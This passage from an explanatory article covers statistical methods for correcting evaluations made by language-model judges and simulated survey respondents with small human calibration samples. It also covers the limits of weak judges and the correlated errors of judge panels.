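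The model can be badly wrong without biasing this estimate, because its average error appears in both terms and cancels. The method does rely on four assumptions:

- The calibration items are a random sample from the population of interest, or the tester knows each item's chance of selection and can adjust for it.
- The model, prompt and settings are the same for both sets of items.
- Nobody has used the calibration answers to train the model or tune its prompt.
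- The human answers are what the tester wants to measure. If the raters are careless, the corrected estimate reproduces their mistakes.

Reusing an old calibration sample can easily break the first assumption. The judge in the first example overstates the pass rate by five points when half of the answers are good, and understates it by one point when 70% are good. A tester who calibrated on the weaker chatbot would subtract five points from the stronger one's 69% and get 64% instead of the true 70%. The formula with error rates would still give 70%, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it.

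However, the difference method remains valid even if the judge's error rates vary between systems, as long as each system gets a new random sample. In Fiedler's biology test, a weighted version correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points (interval 5.9 to 23.7) when the true lead was 4.8. With the second judge, the estimate was 13.7. Both estimates were too high, most likely because they relied on the same calibration questions, which may have happened to suit Gemma.

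### How many human answers a model is worth

The weighted version lets the tester decide how much to rely on the model:

estimate = human average + w × (model average over many items − model average over the calibration sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the model, and a weight of 1 gives the basic method. With the best weight and unlimited model answers, the variance is

(1 − r²) × variance of the human average alone

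where r is the correlation between human and model answers across items. The model's answers account for a share r² of the variation in people's answers, so only the rest still adds uncertainty. One hundred human answers are then worth 100 / (1 − r²), which is about 133 if r is 0.5 and 278 if r is 0.8. To make 100 answers worth 1,000, r would have to be about 0.95.

If model answers are limited, r² becomes r² / (1 + n/N), where n is the number of human answers and N is the number of additional model answers. With a correlation of 0.8, 100 human answers and 1,000 additional model answers give an estimate as precise as 239 human answers alone would.

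These values depend on correlation, not on average error. A simulator that overstates everyone's income by exactly $5,000 has a correlation of 1, and the correction removes its error. The Columbia digital twins correlated with people's answers at only 0.197. At that level, 100 human answers combined with the twins' answers are about as informative as 104 human answers alone.

### The limit for judges no better than the systems they assess

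A judge that is weaker than the systems it assesses can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes/no questions, gets 80 right, and its answers are used as the answer key. System A gets the same 80 right plus five more, and system B gets them right plus 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge got wrong, a system scores only by making the same mistake. A makes 15 of those mistakes and B makes five, so A scores 95 and B scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that this reversal always happens on yes/no questions when every system correctly answers all the questions that the judge gets right.

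Correction can fix the ranking, but it may not save many human labels, even when the judge usually agrees with people. In the table below, a chatbot gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and each judge agrees with people on 90% of the 1,000 answers.

| Judge's behaviour | r² | Worth of 100 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fails all 100 bad answers and 100 good ones | 0.44 | 180 |
| Fails 50 bad answers and 50 good ones | 0.20 | 125 |
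| Passes everything | 0 | 100 |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt's main result is that r² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system it assesses. Combining 100 human labels with the judge's verdicts then gives an estimate no more precise than 200 human labels would give alone, however many verdicts there are. Such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the system gives bad answers, so even the best one, like the first in the table, wrongly flags one good answer for every bad one it catches.

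The proof covers pass/fail scores, randomly chosen items and any unbiased correction method. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit only for the weighted difference method. The limit rises as the judge improves. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it evaluates, 100 labels could be as informative as up to 400 labels without the judge.

In their experiments with pass/fail verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On the exam questions in MMLU, it was often far below two. Those models are old, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the system it judges, so it will apply whenever a new system is as good as the best available judge. A judge can still do better if checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

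The limit doesn't apply to contests between evenly matched chatbots, because its condition fails: each chatbot wins about half of the time, and any useful judge is right more often than that. If the judge's errors are also balanced, r is twice its agreement rate minus 1. Agreement of 85% gives r = 0.7 and makes 100 labels as informative as 196. This is consistent with the paper's MT-Bench results, some of which came close to a factor of two. Agreement of 95% would make 100 labels as informative as 526, but inconsistent human labels can make that rate unattainable. If no judge could agree with MT-Bench's human raters more than about 89% of the time, 100 labels could be as informative as at most about 255.

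### Surveys corrected with 100 human answers

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested these corrections by estimating Americans' average daily calorie intake and their average answers to two opinion questions, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. Four small models simulated the respondents in four ways. For each question, the researchers used 100 real answers to correct the estimate and compared the result with the full survey. The table gives averages over the three questions.

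| How the models simulated people | Error, uncorrected | Error, best weight | Worth of 100 human answers, weight 1 | Worth of 100 human answers, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 55.6% | 4.3% | 68 | 104 |
| Personas based on earlier answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 64 | 107 |
| Training on earlier rounds of the survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | 63 | 102 |
| Training on other survey data | 86.2% | 3.5% | 57 | 101 |

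Correction greatly reduced the error, but nearly all of the reduction came from interviewing the 100 people. The simulations added as much precision as interviewing between one and seven more people (last column). The best single result, for personas on the calorie question, was equivalent to interviewing 14 more, which implies a correlation of about 0.35.

With the weight fixed at 1, using the simulation was worse than ignoring it, because the full variation in the model's answers enters the estimate. If the model's answers vary as much as people's, a weight of 1 helps only when the correlation between the two, r, is above 0.5. The best weight avoids this problem because it is smaller when the model predicts people's answers poorly.

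Krsteski and colleagues also compared ways of dividing a fixed number of human answers between training the model and correcting its results. Using most of the answers for correction worked best. This makes sense because training may improve r a little, but each answer used for training leaves one fewer for measuring the remaining error.

### Why resemblance in past studies is not enough

All of these methods need human answers to the question being studied. Researchers often skip collecting them because a model's answers resembled people's in earlier studies. Hullman and colleagues argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that this resemblance doesn't justify replacing people in a new study. They draw on Ludwig and colleagues (2025), who set out two conditions under which a researcher could safely substitute a model's answers for people's.

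The first condition is that the model wasn't trained on any of the studies the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, because it may have memorised their results. Developers of the largest commercial models don't usually publish their training data, so the researcher can often be sure of this only for studies more recent than that data. In 2025, Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 comparisons of models with human participants and found that only the one by Hewitt and colleagues had tested new scenarios.

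The second condition is that substitution doesn't change the averages used to calculate the result. Small errors can violate this condition if they are correlated with a variable in the analysis. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and both groups give an average of $20 to a charity. A simulator that predicts $21 for Democrats and $19 for Republicans is off by only $1 for each group and gets the overall average right, but it shows a $2 party difference that doesn't exist. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues (2024), labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression result by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

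Only human answers from the new study could show that the second condition holds, and a researcher who has them no longer needs a substitute. This standard is stricter than the one for many scientific instruments, which researchers use outside the exact conditions in which they tested them. People usually understand why a thermometer gives a wrong reading and when to expect one, but a language model's errors change with the topic, the wording and the group it simulates, and nobody can yet predict how. Past resemblance to human answers is some evidence that a simulation will work, but not the guarantee that researchers expect when they test a hypothesis.

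Hullman and colleagues describe one way to generalise safely from past results. A researcher can define a set of scenarios, such as every version of an economic game with two to six players and five possible stakes, and collect human answers for a random sample of them. The model's average accuracy on the sample is then an unbiased estimate of its average accuracy on the whole set, even if it has memorised some scenarios. The estimate doesn't show how accurate the model is on any particular scenario outside the sample.

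For studies meant to confirm a hypothesis, they recommend correcting the simulation with a calibration sample, but acknowledge that the gains so far are modest. Broska and colleagues (2025) added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data was as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, which again implies a correlation of about 0.35. A researcher who has enough human answers to estimate the model's error reliably may not need the model.

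### Simulating first and testing afterwards

Simulation is less risky when researchers use it to choose what to study and then test their choice on people. They can use it to find confusing instructions before paying participants, or to compare fifty versions of a message and take the best five to a human trial. Small human pilots are a poor alternative because a promising result from thirty people is often a fluke.

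How much simulation helps depends on how many of the ideas are good. Suppose 10 of 100 leaflets would change people's minds, and a simulation selects 80% of the effective ones and 40% of the others. That leaves 44 leaflets for the human trial, of which eight work. The success rate in the trial rises from 10% to 18%, which is a useful gain, though most of the selected leaflets still fail. The trial will identify those failures, but nobody will learn that the simulation rejected two effective leaflets, because they won't be tested.

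Hullman and colleagues warn that effects in the social sciences are often small, so even a slight bias in the model can create false leads. In four simulated experiments by Manning and colleagues (2024), the model got the direction of 10 of 12 effects right, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. The model's tendency to exaggerate effects matters less if researchers only want to rank ideas, but they still need to compare some rankings with human results to learn how far down the list a good idea might be.

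### Panels whose members share errors

Instead of correcting one judge, a tester can ask several and take the average or majority verdict. This works well if they make different mistakes. If each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of k judges is

σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

If k judges make independent errors, each with variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²/k. If each pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, the variance is σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, so the average is only as precise as one from k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, eight judges are equivalent to 8 / 4.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.

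Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine judges from seven model families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had given. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. In the same analysis, the human raters were equivalent to 5.79 independent raters.

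All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected at the same error rates. When all nine gave the same answer, it was correct 91% of the time, so a unanimous verdict was weaker evidence than it seemed. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

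Some items are hard for everyone, so the judges' errors would correlate even if the judges worked in completely different ways. Kohli adjusted for this by grouping items according to how much people disagreed about them, and difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. But an item that people find easy may still be hard for language models, so the adjustment is incomplete. The comparison also favours the best judge, which Kohli identified using the correct answers. A tester without labels wouldn't know which judge to pick, and a panel at least avoids relying on the worst one alone.

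Repeating the same judge helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took several verdicts from each judge at temperature 0.7 on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. The correlation between errors in a judge's repeated verdicts was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. Five verdicts from one judge are therefore worth at most 1.05 independent verdicts for Qwen3 and 1.37 for MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Mixed panels of judges from different companies also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

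Other tests of panels have had similar results. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a decision model confidently contradicted the human label. The median verdict of three stronger language models agreed with the decision model in 82 of them. Some of the human labels may therefore be wrong, but we can't find out which ones by adding votes from similar models.

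The same problem affects models that answer questions instead of judging answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but without an answer key nobody could tell which model that was.

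### Corrections without human answers

Some methods try to remove a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, without a calibration sample. But length may also be a sign of quality. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), summary length correlates at 0.79 with human scores in SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. Correcting a judge for length on SummEval made it worse at finding the best summaries. The same correction helped on another dataset, where length was unrelated to quality. A tester needs human verdicts to know whether length is related to quality in a given dataset.

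In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) measure how far a judge's scores move when they make changes that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting an answer. They then shrink all the scores towards a central value and add random noise. This guarantees mathematically that a further change of the same kind has a probability of at most δ of moving the set of scores by more than a chosen distance τ. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the adjusted scores of four judges kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

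The guarantee applies only to the batch of answers tested, and only to the kinds of change the tester measured or others whose effects are no larger. It also does not ensure that the scores are correct, since a program that gave every answer the same score would meet it perfectly. Feuer and colleagues define the ideal verdict as the one the judge would have given without the unwanted bias, and point out that this verdict may be wrong.

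Shrinking the scores is what makes them stable, not the noise, since the formula sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum. But shrinking reduces the real differences between answers by the same proportion, so if reformatting an answer moved it from second place to first before the scores were shrunk, it would still do so afterwards.
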